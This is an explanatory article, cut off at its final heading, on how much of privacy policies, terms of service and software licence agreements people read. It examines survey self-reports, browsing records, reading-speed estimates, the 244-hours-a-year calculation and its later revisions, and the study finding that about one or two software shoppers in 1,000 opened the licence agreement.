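# Reading times and reading rates of privacy policies and terms of service

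## What counts as reading a policy, and how it is measured

Companies ask people to accept privacy policies, terms of service and licence agreements before using a website, an app or a piece of software. A privacy policy is a company's statement of what personal data it collects and what it does with them. Terms of service are the contract for using a website, app or online service, and a licence agreement, often called an end-user licence agreement (EULA), is the contract for using a piece of software. In Pew Research Center's 2019 survey report *Americans and Privacy*, 97% of American adults said that a company had at some time asked them to agree to its privacy policy, and a quarter said that this happened almost every day.

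People often agree to a policy through a clickwrap, a button or box that lets them accept it without opening it, because the page only links to the text. *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) gives examples from TikTok, Pinterest and Instagram and describes the usual layout, an inviting "Join" button with links to the policies above or below it. Companies treat the click as informed consent, meaning that the person knows what they are agreeing to, but the click doesn't show whether the person read the policy or even opened it.

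Privacy policies are based on an idea called notice and choice. A company gives notice by publishing its practices, and each person then chooses whether to accept them or go elsewhere. Notice is one of the Fair Information Practice Principles, a framework that underlies privacy law in much of the world. In *Privacy Policies as Decision-Making Tools*, Jensen and Potts (2004) write that a privacy policy should inform consumers and give them a basis for decisions, since a binding agreement requires the informed consent of all parties. Critics object that requiring a company to disclose its practices does not ensure that anybody can find or use the information. *An Automated Approach to Auditing Disclosure of Third-Party Data Collection* (2018) calls notice and choice "fundamentally untenable" once one counts all the policies that apply to a single site.

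Clicking "I agree" is weak evidence of what a person knew, whatever its legal effect, so researchers have tried several ways to find out whether people read the document. People who must approve an AI system's actions or written work are in a similar position, and researchers have begun to measure their reading in similar ways.

### Asking people whether they read

The cheapest method is a survey. In Pew Research Center's 2019 survey, 9% of adults said they always read a privacy policy before agreeing to it, 13% said often, 38% sometimes and 36% never. Pew also asked those who ever read policies how much they read. Of that group, 22% (13% of all adults) said they read the whole policy, and the rest said they read part of it or glance over it. The survey therefore supports readership figures of 9%, 13%, 22% or 60% (everyone who reads policies at least sometimes), depending on the answer and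 group chosen. Dark Reading's *Americans fed up with lack of data privacy* (2019), for example, reported the 22% without mentioning that it excludes people who never read policies. The article also quotes Lee Rainie, who directed the centre's internet research, calling the figure "a high-water mark", because the centre does not check people's answers.

Pew Research Center's *How Americans View Data Privacy* (2023) reports that 56% of 5,101 adults surveyed in May 2023 said they frequently click "agree" without reading the policy, and 69% described privacy policies as just something to get past. Because the question was worded differently in the earlier survey, the two surveys cannot show whether reading became rarer in between.

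Results from other surveys vary more widely. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite one from 2004 in which 83.7% of more than 2,000 people claimed to read policies and 17.3% said they did not. (These figures add up to 101%, so at least one is wrong.) In another 2004 survey, fewer than 11% of 144 computer security professionals said they always read the privacy policies of sites they visited.

The often-repeated range for readership, from less than 1% to about 65%, comes from Elshout, Elsen and colleagues (2016), in *Study on consumers’ attitudes towards Terms and Conditions (T&Cs)*, a report for the European Commission. They attribute the spread to differences in situation and method, and their footnote cites a study of browsing records alongside a survey. The very low end therefore probably comes from browsing records rather than self-reports. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension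 of online contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019), a review for the British government, describes the whole range as self-reported, which is not quite right. Surveys alone still range from about one person in ten to more than eight in ten, largely because some ask whether people always read these documents and others ask whether they ever do.

People are likely to overstate how much they read, because they have to remember something dull that they did months or years ago and many feel that they ought to have read. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch's participants, who were all over 50, wrote comments such as "I know I should". They claimed to spend 12 to 16 minutes reading the policies of well-known social networks, but spent about a minute and a half on those of an invented one. Hardly anyone has a motive to pretend that they never read policies, so the 36% who say they never do are more believable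 than the 9% who say they read them.

### Recording what people do

The access rate is the share of people who open a document. The website or a program in the browser can record it without surveying anyone. It is the most reliable measure available of non-reading, because a person who never opened the document cannot have read it there. Opening the document is much weaker evidence of reading, since many people close it within seconds.

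Access rates also depend on how a page is built. In Elshout and colleagues' mock online shops, 9.4% of visitors opened the terms when doing so was optional. When the shop made people scroll through the terms, 77.9% reported that they had at least scanned them. The Behavioural Insights Team points out that only the first figure is recorded behaviour. For the second, participants chose from "not at all", "scanned", "more than half" and "read all". The increase therefore reflects both the change in design and a switch from a strict measure to a lenient one, and the two figures aren't enough to separate these effects.

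Time on page is how long a document stays open on a person's screen, whether or not the person is reading it. Ordinary survey software logs it in seconds. A long time is ambiguous because the person may have studied the text or done something else. Much of the research relies on very short times, which are too brief for the person to have read the whole document.

Eye tracking measures reading more directly. The eyes move over a text in quick jumps and rest briefly between them, mostly on single words. A camera can record which words a person looked at, for how long, and where the person went back. A skipped word does not prove inattention. *Legal Text Reader Profiling* (Scozzaro, Colla and colleagues, 2024) cites older research in which readers' eyes rested on 85% of content words but only 35% of function words, such as "of" and "the". A person can also look at a sentence without understanding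 it. The method usually needs special equipment and volunteers who know they are being recorded, so samples are small and people may read more diligently than they would at home.

Informed consent requires understanding, which some studies test with questions about the document. A correct answer doesn't prove that someone read it, because people can guess or learn the information elsewhere. About half of the Dutch consumers whom Elshout and colleagues surveyed said they would look in a shop's "frequently asked questions" for the information they cared about, much of which also appears in the terms. People can also answer incorrectly after reading every word of a badly written text. Asking people to rate their own understanding has the same weakness as other self-reports. In 2019, 68% of Americans who ever read privacy policies told Pew Research Center that they understood at least some of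 what they read, but Pew did not test them.

A planted clause is an absurd or harmful term that researchers put into a document to test whether readers notice it. It avoids the problem of prior knowledge, because nobody could have learned of the clause anywhere else. But it tests only one spot in a long text, and researchers have to infer from a refusal or a comment that someone noticed it. Someone who saw the clause but took it for a joke, or assumed that no court would enforce it, may be recorded as not having noticed it.

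Jensen and Potts argue that a person has to read the whole document for consent to be informed. Where no rule fixes the form and content of policies, users do not know in advance what to look for, so links and keyword searches help little. This demanding standard explains why so many studies compare the time people spend with the time a full reading would take, which requires a reading speed.

### How fast people read

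For a long time, the standard figure for reading speed was 250 words a minute, which researchers took from work published in 1965 on adults with a high-school or college education. The well-known estimate that reading every policy would take an American 244 hours a year is based on this figure, and *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (2022) still uses it. Another common figure, 300 words a minute, is faster than the evidence supports.

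The best evidence on reading speed comes from a 2019 meta-analysis by the psychologist Marc Brysbaert of Ghent University, which pooled the results of earlier studies. Warren (2019) reports in *Most comprehensive review to date finds the average person’s reading speed* that Brysbaert searched for every study that had measured the reading rates of people aged 17 to 60 in languages with the Latin alphabet. He included studies in which people read for pleasure or comprehension, and excluded those in which they had to memorise the text or meet some other special demand. That left 190 studies from 1901 to 2019, with 17,887 participants. The average for non-fiction was 238 words a minute, and most adults fall between 175 and 300. Results varied most in studies with very short passages, from just over 100 to nearly 400 words a minute, and were closer to the average with longer texts. Children, people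 over 60 and people reading in a second language are slower.

Reading speed differs a good deal between individuals. Brysbaert and Vantieghem (2023), in *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate*, timed 94 Dutch speakers on short texts about as hard as newspaper articles. The middle half of the group read at 204 to 276 words a minute, while the slowest person read at 129 and the fastest at 878. The same people were not very consistently fast or slow from one text to the next.

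How people read also depends on their purpose. Huettig and Ferreira (2022), in *The Myth of Normal Reading*, argue that there is no normal way to read, only different ways that suit different goals. They list standard reading tests with average results ranging from 130 to 300 words a minute. They add that people in experiments read in an unusual way, taking in just enough to answer simple questions about things they do not care about. A single figure for "reading speed" is a convention, and a study's estimate of reading time depends on the figure it uses. *Bolder is Better* (2021) assumes that college graduates read 280 words a minute and estimates that a 7,977-word policy takes them a little over 28 minutes. At 250 words a minute the same policy would take about 32 minutes, and at 175 about 46.

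People may well read legal text more slowly than any of these averages. Jensen and Potts scored the policies of 47 popular websites with a formula based on word and sentence length, and the average score corresponded to about two years of college. More than a quarter of adult American internet users at the time had no schooling beyond high school.

MIT News' *Objection* reports research by Eric Martinez, Francis Mollica and Edward Gibson that picks out what makes contracts hard.

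The main source of difficulty is long definitions inserted mid-sentence, which make the reader hold the first half of the sentence in memory while working through the insertion. Non-lawyers understood and recalled more when the definitions had their own sentences, and also when common words such as "tenant" replaced rare ones such as "lessee". The experiments measured comprehension, not speed, so it is only a reasonable guess that people who want to follow such sentences have to slow down or go back.

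Scozzaro and colleagues measured reading time by tracking the eyes of 61 Italians as they read a 488-word regional law about wolves. The readers' eyes rested on each word for 277 milliseconds on average, compared with 198 in a collection of short English texts on general subjects. If reading speed fell in the same proportion, Brysbaert's 238 words a minute would drop to about 170. The actual drop is probably smaller, because the languages differ and the study encouraged slow reading. The researchers had altered eight words of the law, told the participants that the text contained changes, and warned them that questions would follow.

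### The share read

With a reading speed in hand, time on page yields an estimate of how much of a document a person could have read:

share read = (time on page × reading speed) ÷ length of the document

Suppose a privacy policy has 4,000 words and a user keeps it open for 90 seconds. At 240 words a minute, the user could have read 1.5 × 240 = 360 words, or 9% of the policy. At 300 words a minute the figure rises to 11%, and at 175 it falls to under 7%. The user did not read most of the policy at any plausible reading speed, even though the choice of speed greatly affects estimates of how long a full reading takes.

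The result is an upper bound, because the calculation counts every second as reading. Users spend some of the 90 seconds waiting for the page to load, scrolling, looking for the "agree" button or looking away, and rereading a sentence takes time without adding to the total. If legal text is slower to read than ordinary prose, using speeds measured on ordinary prose also makes the estimate too high. The bound can fail for an unusually fast reader, so a cautious study would assume 300 words a minute or more. It also does not apply to skimming, because a user may skim far more than 360 words without taking most of them in. A low share read is therefore good evidence that a person did not read the document through, but a high share can occur even when the user left the page open and walked away.

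Mean time on page can overstate how much most people read. If nine people close a 4,000-word policy after 10 seconds and a tenth leaves it open for an hour, the mean is a little over six minutes, long enough to read 37% of the policy. Yet each of the nine could have read at most 40 words, or 1%. The median time, 10 seconds, describes them far better.

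## The estimate of 244 hours a year, and later counts

The best-known figure about privacy policies is that an American would need 244 hours a year to read them. It comes from *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), in which Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Faith Cranor of Carnegie Mellon University estimated how long it would take to read one policy for every website a person visits. They were testing notice and choice as a basis for American privacy regulation. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had largely let websites regulate themselves, on the theory that those with poor policies would lose visitors and have to improve. McDonald and Cranor wanted to know how much time people would have to spend reading for the theory to work.

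### The calculation

The estimate multiplies the time for one policy by the number of different websites a person visits in a year:

hours a year = (minutes per policy × websites a year) ÷ 60

To estimate how long a privacy policy takes to read, McDonald and Cranor counted the words in the policies of 75 popular websites. They chose the sites from a list of those that AOL search users clicked on most often in October 2005. The policies ranged from 144 to 7,669 words. The median was 2,514 words, which takes about 10 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. They based a low estimate of 8 minutes on the average length of the shorter half of the policies (2,071 words) and a high estimate of 12 minutes on the average length of the longer half (3,112 words).

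McDonald and Cranor knew of no research on how many websites the average person visits in a year, so they used figures for March 2008 from Nielsen, a company that measures audiences. American internet users visited an average of 119 different sites from home that month and 66 from work. McDonald and Cranor assumed that 14 sites were in both counts, which left 171. They multiplied by 12 and then subtracted almost 30% for sites that people return to month after month. That gave 1,462 websites a year, or 244 hours of reading at 10 minutes per site. The low estimate is 181 hours (1,354 sites at 8 minutes each) and the high one is 304 hours (1,518 sites at 12 minutes each).

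The 244 hours a year come to 40 minutes a day, at a time when people spent about 72 minutes a day online. For all 221 million Americans on the internet, the total is 53.8 billion hours a year.

McDonald and Cranor also put a price on the time. They valued an hour of reading at work at $35.86, twice the average hourly wage in March 2008 ($17.93), because the employer loses overheads as well as wages. They valued an hour at home at $4.48, a quarter of the wage, which is roughly what studies suggest people think their free time is worth. They assumed that people would first encounter 467 of the 1,462 policies at work and 995 at home. The reading would then cost $2,791 at work and $743 at home, a total of $3,534 a person and $781 billion for the country.

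The estimate of hours is better founded than the estimate of cost. Reading at work takes up a third of the time but makes up almost four-fifths of the cost. If people did all their reading at home, the national cost would fall from $781 billion to about $240 billion. In their main economic argument, McDonald and Cranor compare the $781 billion with the $21 billion that companies spent on online advertising in 2007. They admit that $21 billion understates what advertising is worth, since sales from direct mail are about ten times what the advertising costs. If the same were true online, advertising would bring in around $210 billion of sales, close to the cost of reading at home.

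Some of the published figures are wrong. In their conclusion, McDonald and Cranor write that reading policies takes about 201 hours a year, although their table gives 244. The 201 is probably left over from an earlier draft, because the same sentence values the time at $3,534, which only follows from 244 hours. NHPR's *To Read All Those Web Privacy Policies* (2012) converts the estimate to about 30 full working days, which is correct for eight-hour days. But Time's *You’d Need 76 Work Days to Read All Your Privacy Policies*, quoting *The Atlantic*, gives 76 working days, or 608 hours. That would fit a reading time of 25 minutes per policy instead of 10. Time prints this figure next to the national total of 53.8 billion hours, which assumes 10 minutes per policy.

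### What happened when people had to find answers

McDonald and Cranor did not expect everyone to read policies word for word, so they also ran an online test of skimming. Each of 212 participants received one of six policies, between 928 and 6,329 words long, and answered five multiple-choice questions about it, such as whether the website used cookies. McDonald and Cranor removed 44 participants as outliers, such as anyone who took five hours over a 20-minute task, but kept those who finished very quickly.

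The median time to answer all five questions ranged from 18 to 26 minutes, depending on the policy. For three policies of about 2,500 words, it was 23 to 24 minutes, more than twice the 10 minutes used in the main calculation for reading every word.

The published skimming estimate is much lower because it uses only the first question, which asked for the company's street address. The address was always in the last few lines, so participants had to get through the whole policy to find it. They took 6.3 minutes on average (the mean of the six medians), and 1,462 × 6.3 ÷ 60 gives 154 hours a year, with a range of 81 to 293. Few people open a privacy policy to find an address, and McDonald and Cranor say that the estimate is low. They chose this measure partly because they could have made the total as long as they liked by adding questions.

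Using the times for all five questions instead gives a yearly total of 439 hours at 18 minutes a policy and 634 hours at 26 minutes. These totals are probably too high for someone who reads policies regularly, since practice would make that person faster. Some participants may also have been doing other things during the test. But answering questions makes people search, reread and check that they have understood, which is closer to informed consent than reading each word once. Informed consent could therefore take more than 244 hours a year.

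Policy length made little difference to the time people took. The longest policy had almost seven times as many words as the shortest, but the highest median time was at most about 1.4 times the lowest. Although word counts predict the time for a full reading well, they are a poor guide to how long people need to look something up.

The times also varied between tests. In an earlier test, 93 people answered similar questions about the same 928-word policy in about six minutes. Out-Law News' *Average privacy policy takes 10 minutes to read, research finds* reports that individual times ran from under a minute to 42 minutes. McDonald and Cranor explain that the earlier figure excludes the time for the first question, which took up a third to a half of the total in the later test. This can't fully explain the difference, because the later test's median for that policy was at least 18 minutes,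 and removing half of that still leaves at least nine.

### How many websites a person visits

The count of 1,462 websites is the weakest part of the calculation. Dark Reading reported on an earlier draft in which the count ran from 119 to 2,220 sites a year, and the reading time from 16 to 444 hours. The lower limit is for someone who visits the same 119 sites every month, and the upper limit is for someone who visits 185 completely new sites every month (119 from home and 66 from work). Nielsen's monthly figures are consistent with any count in that range. In the published version the range is only 1,354 to 1,518, because McDonald and Cranor assumed a particular rate of return visits. The published range of 181 to 304 hours therefore reflects differences in the length of policies and very little of the uncertainty about the number of sites.

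McDonald and Cranor estimated how often people return to the same sites by comparing a week with a month. People visited 40 different sites a week from home. Four weeks of entirely new sites would have made 160, but the monthly count was 119, or 74% of that. At work the figure was 66%. They then applied these percentages to the step from one month to twelve. This makes the yearly estimate high, because the longer the period, the more of the sites a person has already seen. Between a week and a month, a period four times as long brought about three times as many different sites from home and 2.6 times as many from work. If each further fourfold increase in time had the same effect, a year would bring about 1,130 sites, and reading their policies would take 188 hours.

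The monthly count also has a problem. Nielsen found that people visited 105 different sites a month from home and work combined. McDonald and Cranor report this figure, but then use it as the number of sites that people visit only from home, and so reach a total of 171. Nielsen's numbers look odd, since nobody can visit 119 sites from home and only 105 altogether. Most likely, the averages cover different groups of people, and the figure for work leaves out everyone who does not go online there. If so, 105 is the right number for the average user. With McDonald and Cranor's allowance for return visits, it gives about 900 sites and 150 hours a year.

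"The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies" defends its count of sites with a study of 25 people who visited an average of 390 different sites over about 105 days. Someone who visits 112 sites a month, its figure for home use, would reach 390 in that time only if nearly every site were new each month. However, the 25 participants were acquaintances of the researchers and probably used the web more than most people.

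More recent browsing records also suggest lower numbers for the typical person. In *On the Robustness of Topics API to a Re-Identification Attack* (2023), a study of an advertising technology, the median active user visited 30 different websites a week, while a quarter visited 10 or fewer and a quarter 71 or more. *Privacy Limitations Of Interest-based Advertising On The Web* (2022) uses data from the market research company comScore, in which the median computer visited fewer than seven domains a week. These medians are not directly comparable with Nielsen's averages, which heavy users pull upwards, and many people use more than one device. Still, the 244-hour estimate is for an average, and most people probably fall below it.

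The other assumptions err in both directions. Some sites have no policy. *Overcoming Language Barriers* (2025) looked for policies on 35,473 websites aimed at Swiss or other European users and detected one on 40% of them in October 2023, though popular sites are more likely to have one. McDonald and Cranor point out that several sites may belong to one company and share a policy, and that someone who worries only about credit card theft has no reason to read the policy of a site that never asks for a card number.

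On the other hand, the calculation assumes that people read each policy once a year, but policies change more often than that. *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* reports that between 2005 and 2017 about a fifth of sites changed at least one sentence of their policy in any given month. *Privacy Policies over Time* (Amos, Acar and colleagues, 2020) also found that 20.3% of websites had a policy that linked to at least one other policy. McDonald and Cranor think the true reading time might be about double their estimate, because people who want to choose between sites have to read the policies of sites they don't end up using. Their calculation also leaves out terms of service.

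### Thirty-three apps, read aloud

The Norwegian Consumer Council, the country's consumer protection agency, avoided having to count websites by looking at the apps on a phone. According to its *250,000 words of app terms and conditions* (2016), the average Norwegian had 33 apps. The Council picked 33 by type and popularity and downloaded their terms of service and privacy policies, which came to more than 250,000 words. In May 2016 staff and guests read all of it aloud in a live broadcast. Schumacher (2016), in *32-hour live app terms read-a-thon in Norway*, lists YouTube, Netflix, Snapchat, WhatsApp and Instagram among the apps, and notes that the text was partly in Norwegian and partly in English.

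The Local's *App-surd! Norwegians read app terms for 32 hours* (2016) puts the reading time at 31 hours and 49 minutes and the length of the terms at 260,000 words. The Council's own account, *The Consumer Council and friends read app terms for 32 hours* (2016), gives 32 hours in its title but 37 in its text. The text also describes the reading as lasting from nine on Tuesday morning until "5 am Wednesday afternoon". If that means 5 pm, the reading took 32 hours, which agrees with the title and the press.

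The readers took 31 hours and 49 minutes to read 250,000 words aloud, an average of 131 words a minute. Adults usually read aloud at about 183 words a minute, and the Council had predicted a little over 24 hours. Changes of reader and pauses may account for the difference. At the average silent reading speed of 238 words a minute, the same text would take 17.5 hours, or about 32 minutes per app. Most adults would take between 14 and 24 hours to read it silently.

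Seventeen hours is much less than 244 hours a year, and someone who keeps the same apps has to spend it only once, apart from reading updates. The estimate is also easier to defend, because the Council counted real documents for a plausible set of apps without having to guess how many sites people visit. But the Council ran the event as part of a campaign against app terms, and it chose popular apps, whose terms may well be longer than average.

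### How policies have grown

Privacy policies have become much longer since 2008, although how much longer depends on which websites researchers look at. Amos and colleagues collected over a million English-language policies from more than 130,000 websites, using copies of old pages in the Internet Archive. The median length rose from 876 words in early 2009 to 1,522 in late 2019. (Amos and colleagues call this a doubling, but it is an increase of 74%.)

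*Privacy Policies Across the Ages*, by Isabel Wagner, uses a smaller collection of 56,416 different texts from 2,181 sites, mostly popular ones. The mean length was 1,146 words in 2000, 2,159 in March 2011 and 4,191 in March 2021. Wagner put her figures into the 2008 calculation, keeping the 1,462 websites and 250 words a minute, and got 190 hours for 2008 and more than 400 hours for 2021. Her figure for 2008 is lower than 244 because it covers 996 sites, not just 75 of the most popular.

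In March 2019, the mean policy length was 2,178 words in Amos and colleagues' collection but 3,599 in Wagner's. Wagner suggests two reasons for the difference. Some sites first show a short summary, and her software followed the link to the full policy. Amos and colleagues' larger collection also includes many little-known sites, whose policies tend to be shorter. In that collection, the 2018 median among the thousand most popular sites was 3,303 words, which supports the second explanation. People spend much of their time on popular sites but also visit many obscure ones over a year, so the right average for the yearly calculation is probably between the two means.

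New privacy laws account for part of the growth. Wagner compared policies that mention the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, with policies that do not. Between March and June 2018, when the law took effect, policies that mention it grew by 928 words on average and the others by 159. When the California Consumer Privacy Act took effect in 2020, policies that mention that law grew by 1,104 words in six months, while the rest did not grow.

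Switzerland offers a better comparison because its revised law applied to some sites and not others. *Overcoming Language Barriers* measured policies just before the law took effect in 2023 and a month after. The median length rose by about 300 words among sites aimed at Swiss users and by 14 words among sites aimed only at the EU. Some of the Swiss increase may come from sites that published their first policy in those weeks, but laws meant to tell people more about their data have still made policies longer.

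Studies from 2025 and 2026 cover narrower groups of sites, and not all of them found long policies. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, measured 74 versions of privacy policies, up to August 2025, from companies that provide AI chatbots and similar services. The mean length was 3,346 words and the median 2,901. Company averages ranged from 2,113 words at ByteDance to 5,646 at xAI. Tao and colleagues call these policies substantially longer than those of ordinary software, but they compare them with the 2019 figure of 2,178 words. The popular sites Wagner studied already had longer policies in 2021, so the AI companies' policies are of ordinary length for well-known services. Many of them also link to further documents, for example on how the company uses conversations to train its models.

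Smaller businesses often have short privacy policies. *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent* (2025) combined the privacy policies of each American bank in its sample and found a median of 769 words per bank, but 4,017 for the largest banks. *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (2026) reports a mean of 1,943 words and a range from 19 to 11,761 for 91 online shops, nearly all with a policy in Arabic. A few of the links led to something else, such as a returns policy. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on privacy documents, lists averages from earlier studies of between 1,522 and 3,057 words.

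Terms of service are usually longer than privacy policies. In *Analysis of Terms of Service on Social Media Platforms*, Kang and McCosker (2026) collected the terms of 13 platforms between May and December 2025. The shortest, Mastodon's, had about 2,100 words, and the longest, Reddit's and TikTok's, about 7,500. The mean was around 5,000. Reading all 13 sets of terms would take more than four and a half hours.

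Obar (2024), in *Unpacking “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”*, estimated the combined reading time of the terms of service and privacy policies for 70 digital services. Reading them would take an hour or more for 57 of the services, and two hours or more for 34. The documents of TELUS, a Canadian telephone company, had 123,049 words and would take 10.2 hours. Obar evidently assumed about 200 words a minute, so his times would be about a sixth shorter at 238 words a minute.

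The table converts the main measurements into minutes at 238 words a minute.

| Documents | Words | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy policies of 75 popular sites, 2008 study (median) | 2,514 | 11 |
| Privacy policies, broad collection, 2009 (median) | 876 | 4 |
| Privacy policies, broad collection, 2019 (median) | 1,522 | 6 |
| Privacy policies, broad collection, March 2019 (mean) | 2,178 | 9 |
| Privacy policies, mostly popular sites, March 2011 (mean) | 2,159 | 9 |
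| Privacy policies, mostly popular sites, March 2021 (mean) | 4,191 | 18 |
| Privacy policies of AI companies, all versions to August 2025 (mean) | 3,346 | 14 |
| All privacy policies of an American bank, 2025 study (median) | 769 | 3 |
| Terms of service of 13 social platforms, 2025 (mean) | about 5,000 | 21 |

A yearly total has to be based on the mean, because a few very long policies add a lot of reading time but barely affect the median. McDonald and Cranor multiplied the median by the number of sites, which would make their total too low if their 75 policies included a few very long ones.

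### Counts by campaigners and a vendor

Companies and campaign groups have published their own totals, which are often higher. NordVPN has a commercial interest in a large number because it sells software marketed as protecting privacy. Its *Nine hours to read the privacy policies* puts the average American policy at 6,938 words and the monthly reading for 96 websites at 46.6 hours. The average seems to come from the country's 20 most visited websites, since reading 20 policies of that length takes a little over nine and a half hours, close to the nine in the title. If so, NordVPN applied the average policy length from those 20 sites to all 96. Multiplying the monthly total by 12 would also overstate the annual total, because people return to many of the same sites.

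A very similar number appears in an official document. UNSW's *Worried your address, birth date or health data is being sold?* (2024) reports that Australia's competition regulator cited "a recent study" in which reading every policy would take consumers over 46 hours a month. The article does not name the study, which may be a version of NordVPN's count. If so, the regulator relied on a vendor's estimate.

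*Average Australian must consent to 467,000 words worth of privacy policies*, by the Australian consumer group CHOICE, gives a lower figure of a little over 31 hours per person to read 116 policies. The policies average about 4,000 words each, close to Wagner's average for 2021.

The highest total comes from *The cost of managing your privacy* (Gupta and Campbell, 2024), from the Consumer Policy Research Centre, an Australian think-tank. Nine people logged every website and app they used over 24 hours in May 2024 and counted the words in each privacy policy. The average policy had 13,323 words, and reading all the policies from that day would have taken 14 hours on average.

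The method has an advantage over the 2008 estimate because participants recorded what they actually used, but the average is misleading. Of the five longest policies Gupta and Campbell list, only Microsoft's (90,119 words), Meta's and WhatsApp's are longer than 13,323 words. Participants also counted a site again when they visited it on a second device, so a few very long policies were probably counted several times in the average. Gupta and Campbell also wrongly state in the introduction that some policies exceed 300,000 words, a figure that was one participant's total for the whole day.

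### The estimate recomputed

The next table repeats the 2008 calculation at 238 words a minute. One column uses the mean length from the broad collection in 2019 (2,178 words), and the other uses the mean for mostly popular sites in 2021 (4,191 words). The first row keeps the original number of websites. The other rows assume that people visit fewer new sites as the year goes on, at the rate implied by Nielsen's weekly and monthly figures. At that rate, a person visits about 21 times as many different sites in a year as in a week.

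| Websites a year | Hours at 2,178 words | Hours at 4,191 words |
|---|---|---|
| 1,462 (the 2008 estimate) | 223 | 429 |
| 1,130 (171 sites in a month) | 172 | 332 |
| 740 (105 sites in a month) | 113 | 217 |
| 630 (30 sites in a week) | 96 | 185 |
| 150 (7 sites in a week) | 23 | 44 |

Someone who reads at 175 words a minute would need 36% more time, and someone who reads at 300 would need 21% less. For an average user, the second and third rows are the most believable, and they range from 113 to 332 hours. The 244 hours falls inside that range partly by luck, because the original count of websites was probably too high and policies have grown since. For a light user, 244 hours is far too high, though 23 hours is still almost three working days.

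The yearly total shows that people could not realistically read everything they agree to, though they could usually read any one policy, since most take between 5 and 20 minutes. Someone who skips a policy is therefore making a choice, and may have good reason, because spending that long on every policy would take weeks. Software licence agreements are a useful case because people install software less often than they visit websites, and sometimes pay for it.

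## How many software buyers open the licence agreement

Very few people who shop for software online open the licence agreement before they buy. The best evidence comes from *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009), which uses browsing records from January 2007. The final version of the study, published in 2014, covers 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and reports that one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the agreement. The 2009 working paper reports the same rate for 45,091 households and 66 companies.

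Bakos and colleagues tested the idea that the few buyers who read contract terms, an "informed minority", might by their choices keep sellers fair to everyone. Scholars and judges had used this idea to argue against regulating standard contracts. Both sides of the debate over regulation accepted that most buyers don't read the terms, but nobody had measured whether one buyer in five read them or one in a thousand.

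### Finding the shoppers

The records came from a market research company that had recruited 92,411 households to represent all American households with internet access. The households agreed to install a program that logged every page they visited and how long they spent there. Only about half of them visited the websites of the software companies in the working paper. The Behavioural Insights Team describes the study as covering more than 90,000 households, which is the size of the whole panel.

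Of the 66 companies, 56 sold software and 10 gave it away. Bakos and colleagues found 274 licence agreement pages on the companies' sites and searched the records for those pages' addresses.

Many visitors to a software company's site don't plan to buy anything and may only want a manual or help with a program they already own. Bakos and colleagues excluded visits to the parts of a site that deal only with manuals or support, then tried three definitions of a shopper: someone who viewed at least two pages, someone who viewed at least five, and someone who started to check out. The page-count definitions include people who were only looking around, while the checkout definition misses anyone who read the agreement, disliked it and left. Because people often return to a site several times before they buy, the researchers counted visits both by single session and by month.

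Bakos and colleagues counted anyone who had the agreement open for more than a second as a reader. They chose this rule because it tends to overstate the size of the informed minority by including even people who clicked by accident.

### How many opened it, and for how long

The table shows how many visits included a look at the agreement.

| Definition of a shopper | Paid software | Free software |
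|---|---|---|
| At least 2 pages in a session | 55 of 120,545 (0.05%) | 40 of 28,007 (0.14%) |
| At least 5 pages in a session | 50 of 67,769 (0.07%) | 30 of 13,520 (0.22%) |
| Started checkout in a session | 5 of 5,509 (0.09%) | none possible |
| At least 2 pages in a month | 53 of 63,272 (0.08%) | 42 of 11,010 (0.38%) |
| At least 5 pages in a month | 49 of 40,697 (0.12%) | 34 of 5,370 (0.63%) |
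| Started checkout in a month | 6 of 3,534 (0.17%) | none possible |

(The working paper prints 0.11% for 5 of 5,509, which is a slip.)

"One or two in 1,000" describes the monthly figures for paid software. The rate is as low as one in 2,000 when measured by session, and it reaches six in 1,000 for free software. The checkout figures are imprecise because only six readers were found among 3,534 visits, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.06% to 0.37%. The result also depends on who counts as a shopper. Bakos and colleagues calculated from their monthly data that the informed minority would be at most 1.37% of shoppers, a figure that assumes every real shopper who skipped the agreement went on to the checkout.

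People who opened an agreement for paid software spent a median of 29 seconds on the page. The agreements averaged 2,277 words, which would take nine and a half minutes to read at 238 words a minute. At that rate, a person could read 115 words in 29 seconds, or about 5% of an average agreement. The five people who opened an agreement in a checkout session spent a median of 60 seconds on it, enough to read about a tenth of an average agreement.

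These rates are far below what people report about themselves. Bakos and colleagues cite a survey of 92 law students in which 4% of those who shopped online said they generally read such contracts, and most of the others said they would read them in some circumstances. The rates are also far below the 9.4% of visitors who opened the terms in Elshout and colleagues' mock shops. Both groups knew they were being studied, but the panel members were going about their ordinary business for a month and had probably stopped thinking about it.

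A large limitation of the study is that it measures only voluntary reading. Bakos and colleagues began with 197 suitable companies and dropped those that did not publish their agreements online or that made buyers agree during checkout, so opening the agreement was optional at all the remaining companies. The results therefore can't show how many people open an agreement when they have to accept it through a clickwrap. The tracking program also couldn't record agreements that appeared during software installation, because those are not web pages.

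Reading the agreement during installation matters more for consent than for competition. A buyer who first sees it then can still refuse it, but has usually already chosen a seller and paid. Only buyers who read it beforehand can choose another seller because of the terms, and the informed-minority argument depends on those buyers.

The panel may also have been unusual. People willing to let a company log all their browsing are perhaps less wary of fine print than others. This is unlikely to have turned a rate of 10% into one of 0.2%, but it could account for a twofold or threefold difference.

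### Who was more likely to look

Visitors to sites with free software opened the agreement three to five times as often as visitors to sites that sold it. Bakos and colleagues suggest that people suspect a catch when a product costs nothing. Shoppers were also more likely to open the agreements of small companies. Under the broader definitions of a shopper, the odds fell by about a quarter with each doubling of a company's revenue. This may be partly because people trust big companies and check up on obscure ones. Trust cannot fully explain it, because publicly listed companies, which are usually better known, had higher odds than private companies of the same size.

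Bakos and colleagues also report that older and richer shoppers were more likely to open the agreement. The evidence for this is thin. The estimates for age and income point that way in all six versions of the analysis, but each is statistically significant only in the version based on checkout sessions. Shoppers opened just five agreements in those sessions, far too few to separate the effects of seven variables.

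### The argument that a few readers are enough

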